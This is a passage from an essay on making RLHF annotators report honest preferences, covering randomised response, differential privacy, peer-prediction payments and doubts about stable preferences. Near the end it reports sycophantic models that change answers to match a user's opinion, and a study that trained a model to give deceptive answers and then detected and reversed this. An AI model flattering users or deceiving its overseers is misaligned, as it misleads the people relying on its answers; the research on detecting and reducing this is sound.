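A list experiment hides each annotator's answer in a total. Suppose 1,000 annotators see three harmless statements, such as "I work best in the morning", and say how many are true of them, but not which. Another 1,000, chosen at random, see the same three statements plus "I prefer the response that criticises the plan". If the averages are 1.50 and 2.12, the difference of 0.62 means that about 62% of annotators prefer the critical response.

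The method is even less precise than the spinner. If each harmless statement is true of half the annotators, independently of the others, the standard error is 4.2 points, compared with 1.1 if all 2,000 had answered directly and honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 15 times as many annotators.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which uses list experiments to study the beliefs of AI models, sets out two assumptions behind the calculation, that people report their totals truthfully and that adding the sensitive statement does not change their answers to the others. The total can also reveal an individual's preference. In this example, about 8% of the annotators who see the longer list would have to answer "four", which shows that they prefer the criticism.

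A list experiment gives an average for a group, not a label for each comparison. A developer could use one to check whether annotators hide their views on some kind of question, but training a reward model this way would require a separate experiment for every pair of responses. Randomised response gives a label for every comparison, although some of the labels are wrong.

### Training on flipped labels

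Machine-learning researchers have adopted Warner's method to protect annotators' privacy. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) shows how to learn a reward when a device randomly flips some labels before the developer sees them. The paper uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person's data. Under its version, local label differential privacy, seeing a label can change the odds that the annotator preferred a particular response by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The device meets this limit if it keeps the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The spinner's probability of 3/4 therefore corresponds to ε = log 3, or about 1.1.

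A developer who trained on the flipped labels as if they were ordinary ones would find a score difference of −0.25 between praise and criticism, half the true −0.5. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, give a corrected loss. Write d for r(A) − r(B), q for the chance that the device keeps the true label, and z for the label the developer receives, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The loss for one comparison is then

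−log(1 − σ(d)) − d · (z − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

The correction applies the spinner formula to each label separately. With no flipping, q is 1 and the corrected loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. At q = 3/4, a label for A counts as 1.5 and a label for B as −0.5. If 43.9% of the labels favour A, their average value is 0.439 × 1.5 − 0.561 × 0.5 = 0.378. The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals that average, which gives d = −0.5.

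In both papers' theory, flipping multiplies the error from limited data by 1 / (2q − 1). Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that no method using such private labels can do much better. These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The table shows the trade-off. Its third column assumes a supervisor who knows that 62.2% of annotators prefer the criticism and then sees one annotator report that preference.

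| Chance of keeping the true label | ε | Supervisor's confidence that she prefers criticism | Error multiplied by | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 94% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 1.1 | 83% | 2 | 4 times |
| 60% | 0.4 | 71% | 5 | 25 times |

These figures are for a single answer, and the protection weakens as an annotator gives more answers. In 100 comparisons, someone who always prefers criticism would report preferring it about 75 times, while someone who always prefers praise would report preferring criticism about 25 times, so a supervisor could easily tell them apart. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* that ε for a whole person can grow in proportion to the number of answers. An annotator who works full time would need a much noisier device, or a system that spreads related comparisons among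 many people.

### Privacy and candour

Several methods apply the idea to language models. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the DPO loss for random flips, and reports better results than ordinary DPO on noisy versions of tasks that include Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use PrivDPO to train models of up to 32 billion parameters. They object that plain label flipping biases DPO, which is true unless the developer corrects the loss. PrivDPO randomises the training updates instead. At ε = log 3, each update has a 3/4 chance of pushing the model somewhat too hard towards the preferred response and a 1/4 chance of pushing it the other way, so the updates are correct on average. Flipping the labels and correcting the loss gives exactly the same mix of updates for a given model. With PrivDPO, though,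 the trainer holds the real labels, so the method protects annotators from people who later inspect the model, but not from the company.

Qi and colleagues trained models on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, after taking the median answer to each question and randomly changing some of the medians. They then used another set of opinion surveys to test how closely a model's answers matched those of people in different countries, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. With randomised labels it scored 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5, so moderate privacy lowered the score only slightly. But the method couldn't have made the people surveyed more candid, because they had answered long before the randomisation.

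None of these papers tests whether randomising labels reduces social pressure. They treat the annotator's label as a true preference that needs hiding. Chowdhury and colleagues come closest by noting that some annotators may be unwilling to share their answers openly, but their experiments use simulated data.

The corrected loss can't remove social pressure by itself, because it corrects only for the device's flips. If annotators don't trust the device and still favour praise in 66.8% of their answers, 58.4% of the labels will favour praise after flipping, and the loss will recover the 66.8%.

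To test whether the device helps, a company could randomly assign some annotators to answer under their names as usual and others to have their labels flipped, with a full explanation of how this protects them. With 1,000 people in each group, each giving one answer, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect the 29-point effect in the business plan example, but not the 4-point bias that Blair and colleagues found for racial prejudice.

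### When people distrust or misunderstand the method

Evidence is mixed on whether randomised response makes people answer surveys more honestly. Höglinger and Jann cite a review, mostly of face-to-face and paper surveys from before 2000, which found that randomised response was more accurate than direct questions on average, though results varied a lot. Newer online studies were less encouraging. Most studies couldn't check individual answers, and instead assumed that if more people admitted to something embarrassing, more were telling the truth.

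Höglinger and Jann tested that assumption with about 6,150 Mechanical Turk workers, who could win $2 by cheating in a dice game. In one game, workers privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. Nobody could identify individual cheats, but honest players should win only one time in six, so the researchers estimated that about 25% of workers cheated. In the other game, workers had to roll a six to win, and the website recorded the roll. About 5% cheated. The researchers then asked the workers whether they had been honest, either directly or with a randomised method.

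In the prediction game, only 10% of cheaters confessed when asked directly. The forced-response method did no better, and the unrelated-question method raised the figure to 15%, though the increase could be due to chance. The crosswise method raised it to almost 30%, but about 11% of the honest players also appeared to confess. Its overall estimate of cheating was just over 15%, the closest to the truth, but about half of that came from people who hadn't cheated. In the other game, it overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. Höglinger and Jann conclude that none of the methods worked better than asking directly.

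The forced-response method produced a slightly negative estimate of cheating in the recorded game. This can happen when some people refuse to give the embarrassing answer after the device selects it for them, so that fewer people give it than chance alone would produce. In nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found that one reason for such refusals was people's worry that others would take an innocent answer for an admission. Some of the resulting estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or the researchers described it as desirable.

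Annotators could have the same worry. Suppose that one in five of those who should report criticism, either because they prefer it or because the spinner tells them to, reports praise instead. The share of reports for praise rises from 43.9% to 55.1%, and the formula turns this into an estimate of 60.2%. Direct questions gave 66.8%, so this much disobedience removes most of the benefit. It changes the reports by 11 points but the estimate by 22. Zhou and colleagues' theory predicts this doubling, since the formula magnifies errors that enter after the flip but not errors from before it.

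A developer could avoid this problem by having software randomly flip the labels. The annotator would click the response she prefers, without having to follow confusing instructions or report something she doesn't believe. But she would have to trust that nobody keeps a record of her original click. Using a spinner to randomize her own answers would require less trust, but the method would then depend more on her cooperation.

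Defenders of the crosswise method have responded to the charge that its higher estimates come from confusion. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) designed a study to separate random answers from greater honesty, and argue that the method does more than collect random answers. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* examines whether it helps to explain the method at length and check that people understand it. *Nothing but the truth?* acknowledges false confessions, but notes that they inflate the estimate mainly when the behaviour is very rare.

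That last point makes the method seem better suited to preference data than to measuring cheating. People who answer at random pull the crosswise estimate towards 50%. If 20% of people do this, an estimate that should be 5% becomes 14%, nearly three times the true figure. In the business plan example, 37.8% becomes only 40.2%, which still correctly puts criticism ahead. Refusals are a greater danger to annotation than confusion is, because they all push the estimate towards the approved answer.

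### Changing the question and the training

John and colleagues' finding about framing suggests a simpler approach. A company could tell annotators that good reviewers often choose critical responses. This might make it less awkward to report preferring them, but annotators might also choose them because the company seems to want that.

Companies can't avoid influencing annotators. They select, train and give feedback to them, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, and any question has to use some wording. Rewording questions doesn't have a reliable effect, either. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tested rewording on language models standing in for survey respondents, and the same kind of change brought the models' answers closer to real people's on some topics and further away on others.

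In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to answer the way a learning algorithm assumes people do. Their subjects compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Because the researchers taught everyone these rules first, the researchers knew the true reward and could check what the algorithm learned.

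Some algorithms assume people prefer the path that scores more points. Others assume they prefer the path with better decisions, which may score less at first but leave the vehicle closer to its goal. The researchers tried to get people to choose in line with each assumption.

| What the researchers changed | Shift towards judging points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each path | Clear | Clear |
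| Taught people to judge this way | Clear | Clear |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | Clear | None |
| Changed only the question | Small | Not statistically significant |

Each condition had about 40 participants in the experiment with displayed numbers, but only nine or ten in the other experiments. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to make people judge points, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to make them judge decisions. They suspect that the failure in the third row occurred because learning to judge decisions and then learning a new game tired people out.

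Attempts to influence people's answers sometimes went wrong. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck. The clearest effect was to make people judge the vehicle's decisions instead. Most of the interventions led the algorithm to learn a better reward, but teaching people to judge points led it to learn a comparatively poor one, even though their answers matched the algorithm's assumption more closely.

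Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. This is easier to defend in a game, where everyone has learned the same rules. A person may say that one path has better immediate outcomes and still think the other is better overall. Her answer is honest, but an algorithm will interpret it correctly only if it accounts for which question she answered.

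Preference comparisons for chatbots have no such rules, so training annotators could easily change what they say they value. Even telling them what the data are for can change their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

Annotator training removes a distortion when it helps annotators answer the intended question without telling them which answer to give. Asking "Which response would help this person decide whether to invest?" makes it clear that they should put politeness aside, but they still have to judge the plan themselves. Instructing them to prefer critical responses gives them the answer, which adds a demand effect.

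A developer could tell the two apart by including sound business plans as well as flawed ones. Suppose that before training, annotators choose praise for 66.8% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones. If training lowers praise for flawed plans to 40% and leaves praise for sound plans at 90%, annotators are probably judging more candidly or more carefully. If praise for sound plans also falls, to 65%, they have probably learned that the company likes criticism.

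This check needs plans whose quality is already known, and many moral and personal questions have no agreed answers. For those questions, a developer could train one group of annotators to emphasise kindness and another to emphasise frankness, much as de Quidt and colleagues gave people opposite hints. Both groups would then judge the same comparisons. The further apart their answers are, the more the labels depend on the training.

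## Paying annotators for honest comparisons

Privacy removes a reason to misreport, and paying annotators might also encourage honesty. But a company can't check whether a stated preference is true. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that avoid the need to check by scoring each person's answer against other people's.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays people for giving the same answer as someone else. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) explains that this works when people think others most likely observed the same thing they did. Two people who count the customers in the same restaurant do best to report their real counts. But someone who dislikes a highly rated product may conclude that he got a bad one and that most buyers are satisfied. He would earn more by saying that he is satisfied too.

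Annotators who compare praise and criticism of the flawed business plan could face the same problem. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that 50% or only 10% of all annotators privately prefer the criticism. An annotator who prefers the criticism treats her own view as evidence. People like her are five times as common if the figure is 50%, so she gives that possibility a 5 in 6 chance and expects 43% of her colleagues to agree with her. An annotator who prefers the praise expects only 24% to prefer the criticism. The table shows what each can expect to earn if the company pays $1 for matching a random colleague and the colleagues answer honestly.

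| The annotator privately prefers | Expected pay for reporting criticism | Expected pay for reporting praise |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | $0.43 | $0.57 |
| Praise | $0.24 | $0.76 |

Both do better by reporting praise. As more annotators realise this, praise becomes an even safer choice, until everyone reports it and the company learns nothing about what they prefer.

### The Bayesian truth serum

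Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. In the business plan example, about 62% of annotators privately prefer the criticism. If they all answer honestly but had predicted a share of only 40%, criticism scores ln(0.62/0.40) = 0.44 and praise scores ln(0.38/0.60) = −0.46.

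People also earn a score for their predictions, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Predicting 40% here scores -0.10. When the two scores have equal weight, the group's total is always zero, so a company would add the scores to a base fee.

The method relies on people's tendency to think their own views and habits are more common than others do. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) gives Prelec's example of a person who has had more than 20 recent sexual partners. Even if he lies about it, he will probably give a higher estimate than other people of how common such behaviour is. Each person therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share their true answer. Prelec shows that honesty gives the highest expected score even to people who think they are in the minority. The expected scores below assume the same beliefs as before and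 a large, honest group.

| The annotator privately prefers | Expected score for reporting criticism | Expected score for reporting praise |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| Praise | −0.45 | +0.03 |

The proof treats each answer as a piece of evidence about how opinion is really split. Write ω for the real split, k for the answer and j for a colleague's own opinion. In a large, honest group, Bayes' rule turns the score for answer k into

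the average over colleagues of ln[P(ω | j, k) / P(ω | j)].

The score for answer k is how much learning of one more person with opinion k would raise a colleague's confidence in the truth. An annotator's real opinion is genuine evidence, which she expects to bring her colleagues closer to the truth on average, whereas a false answer would mislead them. She therefore expects the honest answer to score best.

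The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinion might be split, and that people with different opinions draw different conclusions from those beliefs. It also assumes that people care only about their expected score and that the others are honest. The group must also be large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) points out that the size needed depends on people's starting beliefs, which the person running the survey doesn't know.

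### Using a third response to check a comparison

Asking for a prediction with every comparison would add a lot of work to a batch of thousands. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment that needs only the comparisons. It relies on transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers B to A and C to B tends to prefer C to A.

Suppose Ann compares responses A and B and prefers B. Her choice suggests that A is weak and B is strong, so a third response, C, will probably beat A and lose to B. The company has Bob compare C with A and Carol compare C with B. To write the payment, let Ann's report be +1 if she chooses B and −1 if she chooses A. Bob's and Carol's reports are +1 if they choose C and −1 otherwise. Ann earns

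(Ann × Bob) − (Ann × Carol).

If Ann reports that B is better than A, she gets a bonus of 2 when Bob picks C over A and Carol picks B over C, a penalty of 2 when Bob and Carol both choose the other way, and nothing otherwise. Suppose everyone would rank the three responses identically and every ranking is equally likely beforehand. When B beats A, C beats A two-thirds of the time and beats B one-third of the time. So if Ann prefers B, she expects to earn 2/3 by reporting B and to lose 2/3 by reporting A.

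If everyone answers at random, or always picks whichever response comes first, the bonuses and penalties cancel out on average. *Carrot and Stick* proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. No equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more than honesty, and the only other one that pays as much is for everybody to report the opposite of what they think. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry model and many other comparison models. The paper also proves that this payment rule is essentially the only one based on three reports that works whenever Ann is more likely to agree with Bob than with Carol.

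They tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of the people would have earned a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But nobody was paid, so the test doesn't show that paying people would make them more honest. The researchers had also chosen people of similar backgrounds (women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same parts of Japan) to reduce disagreement.

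That choice matters because the theorem assumes that annotators are interchangeable, each seeing a noisy version of the same ranking. *Carrot and Stick* warns that this assumption may fail for political opinions, where people are polarised. If Ann knows that Bob and Carol rank everything in the opposite order to her, she expects to lose 2/3 by being honest and gain 2/3 by lying. For data about values, the rule could therefore put pressure on people with unusual views to lie.

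### Paying for agreement on rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to paying annotators for agreement, but on whole rankings. Each annotator ranks several responses. For every pair, she earns a point if a colleague put the two in the same order and loses a point if the colleague put them in the opposite order. If she ranks three responses B, C, A and her colleague ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so her total is one point.

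Paying for agreement failed earlier because annotators expected praise to win before they had read any responses. The new theorem assumes that, before reading, they consider every response equally likely to be the best. An annotator's own judgment is then her best guide to her colleagues' judgments, so she does best by reporting it. Annotators can differ in accuracy, as long as each is more likely to rank any two responses correctly than incorrectly.

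Under these assumptions, an honest ranking raises the annotator's average pay and gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other ranking would. This is useful for annotators who dislike risk or need a minimum score to be hired again. The proof starts with a dishonest ranking and repeatedly swaps neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison, to the order that colleagues are more likely to have chosen.

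In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random ones at every level of pay. With the sushi data, people's real rankings usually earned more than random ones, though not at every level. As the researchers made more random swaps in one person's ranking, that person's average pay fell steadily. As in the earlier test, the payments were hypothetical.

The ranking rule can score a pair only if at least two people have ordered it, while the rule in *Carrot and Stick* can score Ann even if nobody else has compared A with B.

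### When everyone can see which response is more flattering

Annotators could also coordinate on something other than quality. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* gives the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions, and acknowledges that its rule would work less well in such cases. Annotators comparing responses could similarly coordinate on flattery, since anyone can see which response is nicer to the user.

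Suppose annotators who judge quality honestly get each comparison right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Under the ranking rule, two of them agree on 58% of pairs and disagree on 42%, so each earns an average of 0.16 points per pair. If they all rank by flattery, they always agree and each earn one point per pair. Under the rule in *Carrot and Stick*, they would also earn about six times as much from flattery as from honesty. No annotator could gain by being the only one to switch back to honesty. The theorems don't rule this out because they assume that annotators' reports depend only on their judgments of quality.

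The annotators wouldn't have to plan this, because social pressure already pushes them towards the flattering response. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses for each annotator to stop them from coordinating on labels or positions. But shuffling doesn't hide which response is more flattering, and rephrasing would hide this only if it made the responses equally warm.

The truth serum is less exposed to this problem, because people can predict that the flattering answer will be popular. If everyone chooses it and predicts that everyone will, it scores ln(1/1) = 0. This equals the average total score when everyone is honest, so the group gains no extra money by flattering but has no financial reason to stop.

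### Annotators who want to steer the model

Research on strategyproof RLHF deals with annotators who care about what the model learns, whereas peer prediction assumes they care about their pay. Suppose three annotators say how blunt a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. If their real views are 3, 5 and 7, the average is 5. The third annotator can raise it to 6 by reporting 10. If the developer uses the median instead, the result stays at 5, and no annotator can bring it closer to their own view by exaggerating.

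This protects against manipulation without any payment, but it wouldn't help with an annotator who chooses praise to please a supervisor, because she isn't trying to change the model. Chen and colleagues leave out people who deliberately distort the ranking. A real annotation project may have both kinds of annotator.

### When approval matters more than money

Honesty is an equilibrium under these rules only when money is the annotators' only motive. An annotator who also gains approval by choosing praise will weigh that approval against the payment she would give up. In the truth-serum example, an annotator who privately prefers the criticism expects to score 0.39 points more by saying so. If choosing the criticism felt as bad as refusing a charity collector, which DellaVigna and colleagues valued at up to $3.75, the company would have to pay about $9.50 per point to make honesty worthwhile.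 At that rate, she would lose about $9 on the comparison if only 10% of annotators turned out to share her view.

Annotators probably feel less pressure than people who answer the door to a stranger. De Quidt and colleagues estimate that pleasing a researcher is worth about as much to people as a 20% rise in performance pay, which a company could afford to offset. But annotators may also want to keep their jobs, and a small bonus won't outweigh that. Paying people according to their answers also undermines anonymity.

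Another problem is that an annotator's colleagues feel the same pressure. Suppose half of them say they prefer the praise, whatever they actually think. The table shows the average score of an annotator who privately prefers the criticism and holds the same beliefs as before.

| What her colleagues do | Score for reporting criticism | Score for reporting praise |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | +0.20 | −0.19 |
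| Half always report praise, and everyone predicts this | +0.20 | −0.07 |
| Half always report praise, and nobody predicts this | −0.49 | +0.16 |

The truth serum still rewards honesty, though less, if people know how often their colleagues give in. Mytsyk and colleagues prove a general version of this result for large groups, whatever share gives in, as long as some answers are honest. If people don't foresee the conformity, praise is more common than they predicted, and the truth serum rewards it. Annotators might learn to predict better over many comparisons, but only if they saw the results. Overestimating how many colleagues will choose praise would help, because criticism would then be more common than predicted.

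A group can also settle on answers that carry no information. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to set the payments so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium, including those in which everyone gives the same answer. The proof covers questions with two possible answers, and the buyer has to know in advance how people's opinions are related. It also compares only the payments, so if annotators gain approval by choosing praise, the equilibrium in which everyone does so may still be the most attractive.

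None of this helps an annotator who has no opinion to report. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) note that the truth serum rewards people for reporting what they think, but not necessarily for finding out what they think. They propose large rewards for predicting a survey's results before taking it, to encourage people to study the options. In their model, this can make the average answer match what informed people would say. But their method for measuring how much people value a product also offers to sell it to them, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. An annotator has nothing to buy and so lacks this reason, and one who expected social pressure could win the prediction reward by correctly predicting the polite answers.

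### What happened when researchers paid people

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Kong and colleagues describe a Mechanical Turk study by Gao and others in which workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. Many people apparently tell the truth when they have no reason to lie, and a complicated payment may prompt them to look for a better strategy. The study did little to encourage honesty, though. The task took almost no effort, and the workers were shown the payments but not told that honesty could be their best choice.

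The truth serum has done better. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, some of which didn't exist. People paid by their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes, even when the researchers also gave them a financial reason to exaggerate. It is encouraging that the truth serum overcame a competing reward, but that reward was money, and participants didn't stand to gain anyone's approval by exaggerating.

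In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried it on a more embarrassing subject by asking more than 2,000 American psychologists about questionable research practices. The researchers promised to donate to charity on each person's behalf. They told some of the psychologists that the size of the donation would depend on a truth-serum score, so honest answers would earn the charity more. In that group, 35% admitted to having reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27% of the others, and 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6%. The effect was larger for practices that psychologists considered harder to defend, as we would expect if shame had kept some of them from admitting what they had done.

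The first increase is about 0.38 in log-odds, roughly a third of the pressure in the business plan example. Few people would falsely confess to misconduct, so the extra admissions were probably honest. Still, the psychologists answered anonymously and weren't paid themselves. They also had to trust the researchers' statement that honesty would raise the donation, so some of the effect may have come from that statement rather than the scoring. Annotators who work under their own names for a company whose wishes they know might respond differently.

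### Training and testing models with the same rules

Some researchers now apply these rules to language models. Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to make small models less sycophantic. They gave a model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion and sampled 64 responses to each question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how often people would answer "true". They treated the 64 responses as if they came from 64 survey respondents and trained the model to earn higher truth-serum scores.

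Before training, the main model (3 billion parameters) changed its answers on 23% of the test questions when the user's opinion was added. After training, it did so on only 4%, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers or human preferences, yet it worked about as well as two methods that did use correct answers. It needed roughly 80 times as much computation as they did. Results on the same test were weaker for the four other models, and three of them changed little, partly because at least one was less sycophantic to begin with.

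The truth serum may not have worked for the reason the theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the model's own answer. Two versions of a related rule with a stronger guarantee of honesty didn't reduce sycophancy significantly. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the truth serum worked because it gives rarer answers a higher reward. Their reward also favours what the model already believes, so it could preserve a mistake.

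Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different rule that scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. The idea is that someone who understands a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a misleading answer is less useful for predicting what others will say. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it on these scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters.

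The rule was also good at telling honest models from deceptive ones. An ordinary AI judge did worse than chance when the models were 5 to 20 times larger than it was, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues leave open what happens if the models collude.

Neither paper paid human annotators or tested whether the rules make people more candid. Training changes a model in whatever way raises its score, but an annotator can accept a lower score to keep a supervisor happy. If such training continues to work, developers may need fewer human labels for questions with a right answer. It helps less with the business plan if the question is how much tact people want, because the models' answers can reflect only what they have already learned about that.

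## Which preference a system should learn

Statistical corrections, privacy and honesty payments all try to recover what annotators privately prefer. The argument for making that the target has three premises:

1. The annotator has a stable private preference, which the report distorts.
2. The social part of the report isn't something the annotator values.
3. The private preference has a better claim to guide the system than the report has.

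If all three premises are true, a developer who finds that pressure added 1.2 to the log-odds of choosing praise for the flawed business plan should subtract that 1.2. But each premise is open to dispute.

### Whether there is a private preference to find

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have a preference for social pressure to distort. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Experiments have also found that people may choose A over B and then give B the higher rating, or change their choice when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate".

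One approach sorts annotators' answers into four kinds. A non-attitude contains no information about values, so developers should discard it or give it less weight. An annotator forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and developers should treat it with caution. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task, and calls for a better task or more careful annotators. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across wordings.

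To find out how often answers are unstable, the researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for people who had scored similar material more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
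| Inconsistent pairs | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In PRISM, the median annotator's rate is much higher than the overall rate, presumably because a few people scored many pairs consistently. The PluriHarms figures come from 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts, so they may not hold for other prompts.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to identical replies to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case of constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the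 other.

They also report that all the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. This is almost true by definition, because they call an unstable answer a non-attitude when the content gives people nothing to form a preference about.

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contained the same request in different words. On these pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0.

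These inconsistencies don't cancel out, because less consistent annotators also judged prompts to be less harmful. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, so a developer who kept only their ratings might just be selecting strict annotators.

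Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a richer noise model, with separate settings for each annotator, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that an answer with no information needs different treatment from one that is informative once the wording is fixed, and that standard noise models handle errors that lean towards leniency poorly. Another objection is that existing methods work well enough, and they reply similarly that averaging may not remove a systematic error.

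Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with wording and content. This response is only partly convincing, because someone can pass an attention check and still click carelessly when rating a greeting.

They answer the objection that repeated questions cost too much by arguing that even a small set of repeats would be informative. They accept that human feedback may become less central as other training methods improve, but expect it to remain important for safety and personalisation. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference data, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

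A person's scores can vary while their preferences stay stable. They may use a 100-point scale differently on different days and still always prefer the same one of two replies, and RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Non-attitudes also only slightly weaken the case for correction. If an annotator has no preference between praise and criticism, subtracting the right amount for social pressure leaves a difference of zero between the two, which is correct.

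Constructed preferences, which people form when they are asked, are a bigger problem. Suppose an annotator favours criticism when she thinks about the money the user could lose, and praise when she thinks about the user's feelings. She has no single private preference of −0.5 for the developer to recover. Letting her answer in private would remove the supervisor's influence, but her answer would still depend on whether the question made her think about the money or the feelings.

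### Whether annotators know what they chose

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choices. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

Many of them defended the response they had rejected. One participant had picked an answer that used Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The answer swapped in wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations written after undetected swaps were as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so asking annotators for reasons is a poor way to check what they prefer.

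The experiment is weaker evidence against private preferences themselves. Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their explanations, and people can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and then forget which. Wu also found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants, including nine who never objected to the swaps but described them afterwards. He rules out a wish to please the researcher as the explanation, but these nine may have felt awkward about contradicting the website. A more direct test would have people compare the same pairs again a week later, with no swaps.

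Wu also cites earlier experiments in which the swaps changed later choices. People shown a face they had rejected became more likely to choose it afterwards, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed changed how they intended to vote. This makes it more plausible that annotators come to agree with their own false reports.

### Whether people value the social part

Some social pressure is a burden, as it was for the donors who wished the charity collector had never come. If annotators feel the same way about a supervisor who likes cheerful replies, a system that learns from their reports will learn to give cheerful replies because of pressure the annotators would rather not face.

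But people also care about belonging to a group and respecting its norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes instrumental from constitutive social influence. Influence is instrumental when, for example, someone follows a norm because it is convenient. It is constitutive when it is part of what the person cares about, as with a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's wish to uphold equality. Subtracting a constitutive influence would remove some of the person's values.

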